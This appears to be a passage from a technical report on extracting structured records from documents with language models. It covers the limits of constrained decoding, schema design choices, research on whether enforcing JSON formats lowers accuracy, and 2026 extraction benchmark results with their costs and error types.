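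Constrained decoding does not guarantee that a list is complete. Suppose a rent schedule names twelve tenants and the model has written nine of them. The grammar permits either a comma and a tenth tenant or a bracket that closes the list, and both lead to a valid record. If the model closes the list, the record omits three tenants and no error appears. A minimum length would help only if someone knew the number of tenants in advance, and Anthropic's mode cannot enforce a minimum above one.

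If the model refuses a request, its output may not follow the schema. OpenAI marks refusals in a separate field. Anthropic's service returns the same success code as for a normal reply, with a stop reason of "refusal", so software that checks only whether the request succeeded would miss the refusal.

Output can also stop before the record is complete. The engine ensures that a valid ending is always reachable, but the model may hit the limit on output length before reaching it. The software then has to try again with a higher limit. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, if the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may produce blank space until it hits the limit, since blank space is legal in JSON.

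The format guarantee has small exceptions. Anthropic's mode may change the capitalisation of a value from a closed list, for example by returning "Conversation Topic 3" where the list has "Conversation topic 3", so the company advises customers to ignore capitalisation when comparing such values.

Constrained decoding cannot determine what an ambiguous field means. Both 150000 and 152250 are valid numbers for annual_rent, and masking does not change their relative probabilities.

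### Schema choices that help

The most important choice is to allow null wherever a document might not contain the value. Making each field required but nullable, as OpenAI's mode does for optional values, also prevents the model from leaving a field out of the record. Even when null is allowed, OpenAI warns that the model may still invent values if the document is unrelated to the schema, so the prompt should specify when to return null.

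Anthropic's limits make this harder for large schemas. A request can include at most 16 fields that allow null and 24 that are optional, so at most 40 fields can go without a value. A company with 60 such fields would have to split the schema across several requests, or reserve a value such as "not stated" for missing text. Anthropic advises making fields required where possible and having the model supply a sensible default. That suits software settings but is dangerous in extraction, because a default looks like a value from the document.

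Closed lists prevent variants such as "per month" and "monthly" from entering the same database column, but they need an option for cases the other values don't cover. If payment_frequency allows only "monthly", "quarterly" and "annual", a lease with weekly rent will get one of those three labels, for the same reason that the lease with no currency got USD. The spam classifier in Google's *Structured outputs* avoids this problem by including "other" among its types.

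Tighter rules can improve the values as well as the format when the correct answer is certain to satisfy them. Nguyen and colleagues gave small and medium-sized open models a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names. When the engine enforced the answer's length as well as its format, results improved by up to 17.4%. An invoice number with a fixed pattern might benefit in the same way. Enforcing a plausible range for the rent is riskier, because masking would replace an out-of-range value with one inside the range. A check after generation would instead flag the value for a person to review. Anthropic's software tools move numeric limits into the field's description rather than enforcing them during generation, and some then check the finished record against those limits.

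Unlike the other choices, descriptions are not enforced by the engine. They help only because the model reads them along with the document. OpenAI recommends clear names and descriptions for important fields. The written definition of annual_rent belongs in that field's description, where it should shift probability from "152" to "150", which a mask cannot do.

The order of the fields can matter too, because the model uses the values it has already written to produce the next one. If monthly_rent comes before annual_rent, the model has already written 12500 when it has to multiply it by twelve. OpenAI and Google keep the order given in the schema, but Anthropic moves optional fields to the end. Anthropic's mode also can't be combined with its standard citations feature, so a company that wants a source for each value has to use a separate method or add fields for the page and the quoted clause.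 The engine can ensure that those fields are filled in, but not that the quotation appears in the lease.

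## Does forcing a format make the answers worse?

A record can fit its schema and still contain a wrong value, such as an incorrect rent. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether requiring a format causes some of these errors. Requiring a format usually means asking for JSON in the prompt and using constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. The 2026 evidence suggests that asking for JSON does more harm than constrained decoding, especially when the format leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. The harm is much greater for small models than for strong ones.

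### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose answers with answers in JSON and two similar formats. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3 8B got 75% right in prose and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. These tests requested the format in the prompt and did not enforce it by masking. 60% of Claude's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, which probably explains much of its drop.

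Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode was competitive with prose and sometimes better.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. It pointed out that the JSON-mode prompt told the model to use a "tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. With rewritten prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 78% with constraints and 77% without them on GSM8K, and 77% with and 73% without on the letter puzzle. Kurt's schema for the puzzle also required exactly four capital letters, so part of that gain may have come from the extra rule.

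Castillo (2024) then ran independent tests for *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* and found worse results on some tasks with GPT-4o-mini but a less clear pattern with Gemini 1.5 Flash. All these models are now obsolete, but Kurt's objection still matters because a fair test of masking has to use the same prompt with and without it.

### Valid records with wrong values

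*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested small models that a company might run on a laptop or phone. Three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic and logic. In a separate test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was asked to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema.

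| Task | Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Short problems | Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Short problems | Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Calendar records | Valid output | 100% | 100% |
| Calendar records | Correct record | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Calendar records | Valid but wrong | 8.5% | 52.0% |

On the short problems, many of the correct answers in the prompt-only condition were in malformed JSON. When only answers that software could use directly are counted, the two methods scored almost the same, at 12.0% and 11.0%. Enforcing the schema mainly turned errors that a program would have rejected into errors it would accept. The effect varied by model, and SmolLM2, the largest of the three, got more answers right when the schema was enforced.

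The calendar result is more worrying for extraction because the correct value was in the request and the model still got it wrong. In 102 of the 104 incorrect records, the only error was the meeting's duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a record with the right person, date, time and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

Forcing a format can also hurt a large model. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 open models on turning lists of facts into records such as orders and invoices. (Token-Oriented Object Notation is a more compact alternative to JSON.) Hermes-4-405B, with 405 billion parameters, got 92.5% of the records right on the first try when it wrote JSON freely, but 35.0% in a constrained JSON mode. When it was shown its errors and allowed up to three retries, it reached 100% in the constrained mode.

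Hermes was an outlier. Average first-try accuracy across all 21 models was 71% without constraints and 70% with them, and one small coding model improved from 0% to 75%. Matveev used only four tasks, repeated ten times at a temperature of 0, so the drop for Hermes means it failed about two more of the four tasks.

### The larger cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. Six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, first in prose and then in four formats, each with and without masking. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Formatting had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model,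 task and format, and in 36 of these the effect was already present without masking.

One likely reason formatted answers were worse is that the models wrote less. In 71% of comparisons the formatted reply was shorter than the prose reply, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the length changed a lot.

Newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the researchers enforced a JSON schema. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano on the three kinds of task changed by −2.0 to +7.6 points. But GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced XML instead. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered only JSON.

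The amount of structure matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) prompted models to answer mathematics problems in JSON, using a long schema that was not enforced. The schema required them to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% in both prose and JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in prose to 52.5% in JSON. Nearly half of Haiku's JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and raising it to 8,192 brought the JSON score back up to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit.

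With a much shorter schema of one reasoning field and one answer field, both Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as in prose, or better. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17%. Fan concludes that a format hurts performance when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. The evidence that formatting doesn't hurt Sonnet is weaker than it looks, because later reruns with the long schema gave scores of 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in Anthropic's service.

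### What the proof guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking cannot be the culprit if everything else stays the same. Their proof fixes the prompt and the model's reasoning, and considers only the final answer. Let Y\* be the correct answer, and P(Y\*) the probability that the model gives it without masking. As before, Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Over the T tokens of the answer, masking changes P(Y\*) to:

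P_C(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y\*)

The probability of Y\* cannot fall, because no Z_t exceeds 1. For example, if P(Y\*) is 0.5 and the model puts 10% of its probability on forbidden tokens at each of two steps, the probability of Y\* rises to 0.5/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.62.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Because the formula also applies to wrong answers that fit the format, and Z_t differs between answers, masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer by more than that of the right one. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z_t), which is 0 if the model would have followed the format anyway and grows as Z_t shrinks.

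The example lease shows how both conclusions can be true. Suppose annual_rent must be a number, and treat each number as one token. The model's first token is 150000 (the correct answer) with probability 0.4 and 12500 (the monthly rent) with probability 0.6. It always stops after 150000, but after 12500 it adds "a month" four times out of five, which makes the value invalid.

| Output | Without masking | With masking | Without masking, retrying until valid |
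|---|---|---|---|
| 150000 | 40% | 40% | 77% |
| 12500 | 12% | 60% | 23% |
| "12500 a month" | 48% | 0% | 0% |

Masking has not made the correct answer less likely, as the proof guarantees. But it has turned every rejected record into a wrong one that the software accepts, much as in Ray's results. Rejecting invalid output and trying again would do better here, because "a month" is a sign that the model has picked the wrong figure, and masking removes that sign. (The last column assumes that each retry is an independent sample. At a temperature of 0, a retry would usually repeat the same mistake.)

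### Testing the proof's assumptions

The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, including null where a value is missing, and counts any answer that doesn't fit the schema as wrong. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON without masking, and 86.7% with masking and a rule that the answer must be a whole number. The model could clearly do the arithmetic, but they rejected JSON inside the markers that chat models often put around code, which a line of ordinary code could have removed. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even when the format was wrong. Under that scoring, masking can lower accuracy by blocking a correct answer in the wrong format, so the 1.6-point loss they found is compatible with the proof.

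The assumption about reasoning is the hardest to satisfy in practice. If the reasoning is inside the JSON, the format can change it, and the proof does not cover the result. Reddy and colleagues give the example "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" With a schema that had only an answer field, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote an unconstrained draft first, it correctly answered 14. The draft also gave the model space to finish the calculation, so the example does not show that masking caused the error.

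The formula also helps interpret Ray's calendar test. All the prompt-only records were valid, and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, accuracy fell to 48.0%. Apart from sampling noise, accuracy could not have fallen if the prompt had been the same and the engine had allowed all those records. Either the prompts differed or the engine blocked some records that fit the schema, perhaps because it required a particular field order or spacing. Ray does not identify the cause, but does report that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the engine. A company can run into the same problem, so it should test the engine as well as the model.

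Nguyen and colleagues tested their claim that ruling out invalid answers can improve results, using eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten were given the problems to solve, and the largest only extracted answers from the other models' reasoning. The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on the letter puzzle, where its score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. The whole gain came from requiring the answer to have four letters, and enforcing JSON alone added nothing for this model.

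In one case the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule forced it to add the missing letter. In others, the rule only removed spaces between letters, which ordinary code could also do. Such a rule would help little with extracting a rent, which could be almost any amount.

### Reason first, format second

Nearly all the 2026 studies recommend letting the model reason before it has to give a formatted answer. There are three common ways to do this. The table shows Nguyen and colleagues' results on the letter puzzle, with JSON and the four-letter rule enforced in every case.

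| Model | Reasoning field inside the JSON | Constraint switched on late | Separate formatting request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 95.7% | Not tested |

A reasoning field is the easiest option to add. OpenAI's own mathematics example has one, a list of steps that comes before the final answer. This approach needs only one request, but the model has to write its reasoning as JSON text, which some small models do very badly. The field must also come first. Anthropic's mode puts optional fields last, so a company using it should make the reasoning field required.

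The order of reasoning and answer can matter even without JSON. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model gave the right answer, to drive, every time. With a product's much longer prompt, which included the instruction to "lead with specifics", it was right at most 30% of the time. In one reply, it recommended walking before working out that the car had to be at the car wash. This is only an illustration, because the test used a single question and the prompts differed in many ways.

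With a separate formatting request, the model first answers in prose, and then it or another model converts the answer to the required format. For the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The approach roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. The second step can also introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. Reddy and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for that step to reduce the overhead. In their tests, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K math benchmark rose from 15.2% to 39.0% when the constrained output was based on a free draft.

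Applying the format constraint late takes only one request. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in an earlier paper. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that would end its reply, and the engine then makes it write the record. In the later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. According to Red Hat (2025), the open-source program vLLM can already apply a schema to only part of the output. Customers of a hosted service can use the method only if the provider supports it.

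Reasoning models separate the two stages automatically. In Lee and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons but worsened it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. Reasoning is a sensible first choice where available, although the company pays for the extra tokens on every document.

### How much of this applies to extraction?

The largest losses occur on problems where the model has to derive the answer. Most extraction doesn't require this. A model that copies a tenant's name or monthly rent has no intermediate steps to write down, so a format that leaves no room for them should do little harm. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller effects on simpler extraction tasks, and the classification results from 2024 are consistent with this.

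The email benchmark by Tenckhoff and colleagues is closer to business use. When the prompt already contained the schema and an example, enforcing the schema lowered the number of fully correct records by only 2%. But wrong or extra values rose by nearly half, partly because replies that had failed without enforcement now produced records. Enforcement could therefore be a poor choice for a company without a good way to find wrong values. A strong model that rarely breaks the format would have few such failures to turn into records.

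Some fields do require reasoning. A lease's end date may depend on a start date, a term and two later amendments, and the annual rent may have to be calculated. For these fields, a company could add a short reasoning field just before the value or use a reasoning model. Often it could avoid the problem by doing the arithmetic in ordinary code.

None of these studies shows whether enforcing a format will make a particular product's answers worse, since results vary with the model, the schema and the engine. A company can test this by running a few hundred of its own documents with and without enforcement, using the same prompt, and counting the correct, rejected and wrongly accepted records separately. The share of valid records is not enough, because the calendar system's records were all valid and it still got more than half its meetings wrong.

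## How often do current models get extracted values wrong, and on which documents?

The best systems tested in mid-2026 got about 95% of values right on short business documents. Models that had to write the whole record in one reply did far worse on long lists, and some services rejected large schemas. In November 2026, the strongest new models got every value right in about 60% of a set of deliberately difficult documents.

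### How one schema produced a 4.6% pass rate

ExtractBench, published by Contextual AI in February 2026, reports a much lower figure, with only 4.6% of fields passing. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 English-language PDFs, each with one of five schemas. A field passed if its value was close enough to a human-written answer. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output, meaning output that parsed and fitted the schema.

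| Documents | Number | Average pages | Fields in schema | Valid output | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 7 | 3 | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| US company filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The company filings lower the overall pass rate. Each filing has 369 fields, compared with 13 in a credit agreement, so the seven filings make up 84% of all field checks, and invalid output scores zero on every field. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%. Including them but weighting all 35 documents equally gives about 25%.

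The zero also doesn't show that the models misread the filings. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output had a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a strict JSON parser rejects. Ordinary code can remove such a comma, and the extracted values may have been mostly right. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing.

There were 103 failures across all five schemas. Empty replies caused 41 and stray commas caused 31. Another 20 occurred because Anthropic's service accepted PDFs of no more than 100 pages at the time, so both Claude models failed on all ten credit agreements. The other four models passed 84% of the fields in the same agreements. Replies that broke off early and documents that exceeded the model's input limit caused the remaining 11 failures.

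The length of a model's output predicted failure better than the length of the document. A credit agreement needs about 900 tokens of output, while a research paper needs about 25,000 because its schema requires every citation. Nesting depth mattered less, as the sports schema had the most levels of nesting, yet 90% of its outputs were valid.

For valid output alone, Ferguson and colleagues report a field accuracy of 72.9%. This better measures how well the models read, although it leaves out the hardest documents, which mostly produced invalid output. It is also difficult to reconcile with the paper's other counts. The 107 valid outputs should cover 1,874 schema fields, of which 844 (45%) passed. The higher figure may count the entries inside lists separately. Lists are scored strictly, so a list of athletes can fail because of its structure even when most of the values are right, which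 helps explain the low score for sports results.

The benchmark has 35 documents and three annotators, and the paper does not report how often the annotators agreed. It is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

### The same documents in structured output mode

Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts using structured output modes, which should eliminate stray commas, but the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs before but which all three providers now rejected. The Claude models now produced valid output only for sports results.

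Where a provider accepted the schema, the effect on accuracy varied. The table shows the share of fields passed on two kinds of document. (It gives each model's own results because the paper's totals for research papers and sports do not match them.)

| Model | Research papers, prompt only | Research papers, structured mode | Credit agreements, prompt only | Credit agreements, structured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
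| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9% | 54.2% | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2% | 9.4% | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 51.0% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 32.3% | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the six models scored slightly higher on research papers in structured mode, even with two zeros for Claude. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 6.2% to 51.0%.

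Ferguson and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did worse on credit agreements because keeping track of the grammar competes with attention to the document. They did not test this, and it seems unlikely because the grammar engine, not the model, does the tracking. They also suggest that a rigid structure stops a model from skipping difficult parts, which is more plausible but also untested. The drop was 22 fields across ten documents, so chance or a difference in how the service presents the schema to the model could also explain it.

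### Long documents lose records

LlamaIndex's ExtractBench is larger and covers more kinds of document. In June and July 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, including tax forms, invoices, insurance valuations and bankruptcy filings. They averaged the F1 scores for individual documents, counting any document that a system failed to process as zero.

Some of the systems were models that read the document and wrote the whole record in a single reply. Others were coding agents, which can write and run programs to inspect a file and check their own output. The rest were specialised extraction services, which handle scanning, reading and formatting for the customer. The table shows a selection. Short documents have up to 10 pages and long ones more than 50.

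| System | Type | Overall F1 | Short | Medium | Long | Cents per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | Service | 95.6% | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Coding agent | 93.6% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 27.8 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | Service | 90.4% | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Single reply | 87.3% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 26.8% | Not priced |
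| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Coding agent | 87.1% | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Single reply | 79.8% | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Single reply | 74.9% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 0.2 |

LlamaIndex makes the top-ranked product, and the test conditions did not favour its competitors. Codex and Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting, and the coding agents had 20 minutes per document. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern within each row, which the company had less reason to influence.

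Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on short documents and 27.9% on long ones. On long documents, 83.7% of the values it returned were correct (precision), but it found only 26.5% of the values the documents contained (recall). A list that is cut short can still fit its schema. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing values to the limited amount of text a model can handle in one pass. The longest list in the benchmark, a register of unclaimed property, has 26,725 rows.

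The systems differed most clearly on tables with more than a thousand rows. Every model that answered in a single reply scored below 10% on them, while Claude Code reached 87.8% and the two best services about 95%. A coding agent can write a program that goes through the rows one by one instead of writing them all out. These figures come from only 12 documents, and the long category has just 20, but the gaps are too wide for the small sample to explain.

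### Schemas that a service will not accept

Some low averages reflect documents that a system never processed. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for 43 of the 370 documents, nearly always because the document or schema exceeded a limit. It rejected even a US wage form with 152 fields. Its average F1 on the documents it processed was about 90%. Claude Code returned nothing for 34 documents and averaged about 96% on the rest. The documents they failed to process were probably harder than most, so neither system would have done quite as well on all 370.

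The way a company connects to a model can matter more than the model. When Zhang and colleagues sent the documents directly to three Claude models for a single reply, all three scored about 30%, whereas Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Rejected requests counted as zero, and Anthropic's limits on optional and nullable fields may explain many of the rejections. The 30% scores may therefore understate how well Claude reads documents.

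### Blank fields, similar values and poor scans

Short documents produce different errors. Forms have many blank fields, and Zhang and colleagues say that models typically fail on dense forms by inventing values for them. The extraction service Datalab made a similar error on a one-page California Medicaid notice about three medical claims. The notice gives each claim a status, such as "approves", but leaves the status of each medical service blank, and Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank field. On the same notice, GPT-5.4 Nano gave a patient's name as "RECIPIENT NAME", which is a column heading.

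A system can also copy a real value into the wrong field. A utility bill may show meter numbers for both gas and electricity, an invoice may show vendor, customer and account numbers in the same format, and a lease may give dates of signing, occupation and first payment that are all within a month of each other. On the medical notice, GPT-5.4 Nano gave one claim's number as 040707, which is a date from the same line. Checking that the value appears somewhere in the document would not catch such a mistake.

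Poor scans cause errors in individual characters. Zhang and colleagues artificially degraded a bankruptcy service list with contact details for 250 parties. Codex ran the words of postal addresses together and garbled the email addresses. Lift, a small open model, changed the surname Fennema to "Pennema". The service Extend got almost everything right but replaced a hyphen in an email address with a full stop. A person could still understand most of the postal addresses, but an email sent to the altered address would not arrive.

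| System | Rotated or image-only pages | Scanned forms | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.9% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 93.9% | 81.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.6% | 71.1% | 74.2% |

No type of page was hardest for every system. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of scan quality, because the columns contain different documents and the scanned forms probably include some whose schemas Gemini and Reducto rejected. A company with many old scans would learn more by testing the same pages before and after lowering their image quality.

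### Cost per page and links to the source

Extracting data from a million pages at July 2026 prices would have cost about $10,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, $81,000 with LlamaExtract Agentic Plus and $278,000 with Codex. Coding agents were much cheaper per page on long documents because the setup cost is spread over more pages. Codex, for example, cost 35.8 cents a page on short documents and 4.3 cents on long ones.

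Paying for a larger model did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 85.2% at 0.7 cents a page in single-reply mode, and GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% at nearly ten times the price. Google's cheapest, middle and most expensive models all scored between 78% and 80%, although the price rose from 0.2 to 3.8 cents. These prices exclude the wages of the people who correct the output, which could easily exceed the cost of the software.

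People checking extracted values need to find each one in the document. Zhang and colleagues measured grounding, or how well systems locate values, at two levels. Page-level grounding requires the correct value and page, while word-level grounding also requires a box around the words. The overlap between the system's box and the reference box must be at least half of the total area they cover. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus had the best word-level F1, at 46.4%, and scored 84.9% at page level. Datalab scored 48.5% at page level and 2.0% at word level.

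The word-level test can fail a box around a whole table cell if the value takes up only a small part of it, even though a reviewer would see the value immediately. The 46.4% therefore understates how often the box would be useful. The single-reply models and coding agents scored zero because they returned no locations, which the researchers' prompts had not asked for.

### Results for models released since September 2026

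LlamaIndex published a harder benchmark in November 2026. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents and eight configurations of extraction services on 100 synthetic documents, and this time asked the agents for the location of each value. The table shows the leading systems and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| System | Documents with every value right | F1 | Word-level grounding F1 | Cents per page |
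|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 61% | 93.1% | 60.3% | 41.2 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 96.3% | 72.2% | 95.2 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 56% | 92.7% | 66.2% | 36.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 46% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 43.9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34% | 86.8% | 47.3% | 20.0 |

GPT-6 Astra had the higher F1, but Opus 5.5 got more documents completely right. Many of Opus's errors were in a few documents that required totals under complicated conditions, where its F1 was only 60.9%, compared with 89.3% for Astra. Astra more often made just one or two errors in a document, which still kept that document from being completely right.

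The documents are difficult because a rule on one page changes the meaning of values on another. In one, a fund reports its holdings and then files amendments, with a note that a restatement replaces all earlier tables. The correct value of one holding is 164,865, from the last restatement. A system that doesn't apply the note would copy 181,170 from the original table and get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong in the same way. In another document, failing to apply a cap to one row of a table makes 21 of 35 fields wrong. Leases with amendments pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since an amendment may have replaced the rent on page 3.

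Omissions also persisted, at least in cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna returned 91 of the 1,277 test results in a patient's record. Its response contained a message that it had included only the first weekly report, but software that loads only the extracted data would not read that message.

More reasoning greatly improved accuracy. In a separate comparison with a one-hour limit, Sonnet 5.5 got 33% of documents completely right at medium effort and 64% at the highest setting tested, which is more than any system in the main results. Its cost rose from 20 to 43 cents a page. GPT-6.1 Terra improved from 11% at low effort to 55% with more reasoning. The main results compare Astra at its highest setting with Opus at medium, so they do not show which model is better at extraction.

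Seven of the documents are single sheets, such as the log of an oil well, that would be several metres long if printed. Each counts as one page, and Astra cost $11.39 per sheet on average. On the other 93 documents, no system averaged more than 23 cents a page for any category.

ExtractBench Pro does not measure how often these models fail on everyday documents, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept mainly documents that few or none of their trial systems could extract perfectly, and made the others harder. They ran each system once and did not measure how well people would do. On this benchmark, the best models of late 2026 still made mistakes when a document had its own definitions and exceptions. Different systems failed on different documents: at least one of the top three got everything right in 84 of the 100.

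### Reading errors and repeated runs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or naming the colours of letters in a sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

That figure is not the share of extraction errors due to misreading, because more than half of the questions included an image and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, which matter more for diagrams than for printed invoices. But reading text in images was also among the tasks on which models were least accurate, although people found it one of the easiest.

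More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. The gains on ExtractBench Pro were large, but the coding agents in that test could straighten a scan or measure a chart with a program, and many of their tasks depended on applying rules. The models in Humanity's First Exam had no tools. For a company with blurred scans, better images may help more than a higher reasoning setting.

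Kelly and colleagues measured consistency by grouping the questions into sets of four close variants and asking each question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

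The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on sets of 16. Its errors fell on the same few questions. If they had been independent, it would have scored only about 70% on the sets (0.978 to the 16th power). Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A company that ran every lease through the same system twice and compared the results would miss these errors.

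### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these scores depend on reference answers, which can be wrong too. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (December 2025), Goh and Mueller reported faulty answers in every public extraction benchmark they examined. One was a set of lease contracts with fields for the parties, the payment terms and the start and end dates. In another, made up of financial news, the answers included a fact for some passages but omitted it for equivalent ones. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells the error-detection software they used for the audit. They give examples but no error rates, so the audit doesn't show how common the errors are.

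Errors in a benchmark's reference answers lower measured document accuracy just as extraction errors do. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, distributed at random, a perfect system would appear to get only 82% of 20-field documents right. Such a benchmark also could not reliably distinguish between two systems with true field accuracies of 99.2% and 99.6%.

Goh and Mueller corrected two of the public sets and added two of their own. The table shows GPT-5's results on all four in late 2025.

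| Documents | Field accuracy | Document accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data tables | 95.6% | 76% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30% |
| Financial news | 94.9% | 70% |
| Text with personal data | 97.9% | 46% |

The personal-data set has 56 possible fields, so a field accuracy of 97.9% still left more than half of the documents with an error. The insurance claim results are harder to interpret because all five models that Goh and Mueller tested scored between 75.0% and 77.5% on fields, although GPT-4.1 Mini is generally much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. The claims may be equally hard for every model, or the remaining disagreements may reflect ambiguous fields and faulty reference answers.

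The newer benchmarks use different methods to avoid wrong reference answers. For many of the real documents in LlamaIndex's July benchmark, Zhang and colleagues accepted a value when several extraction systems agreed on it, and had a person settle the difficult disagreements. This saves a lot of labour, but if all the systems misread a digit in the same way, the misreading becomes the reference answer and a system that reads the digit correctly is marked wrong. On the scanned forms, a person checked every field. For ExtractBench Pro, a program generated each document from known data, which largely removes the problem but means the documents are artificial.

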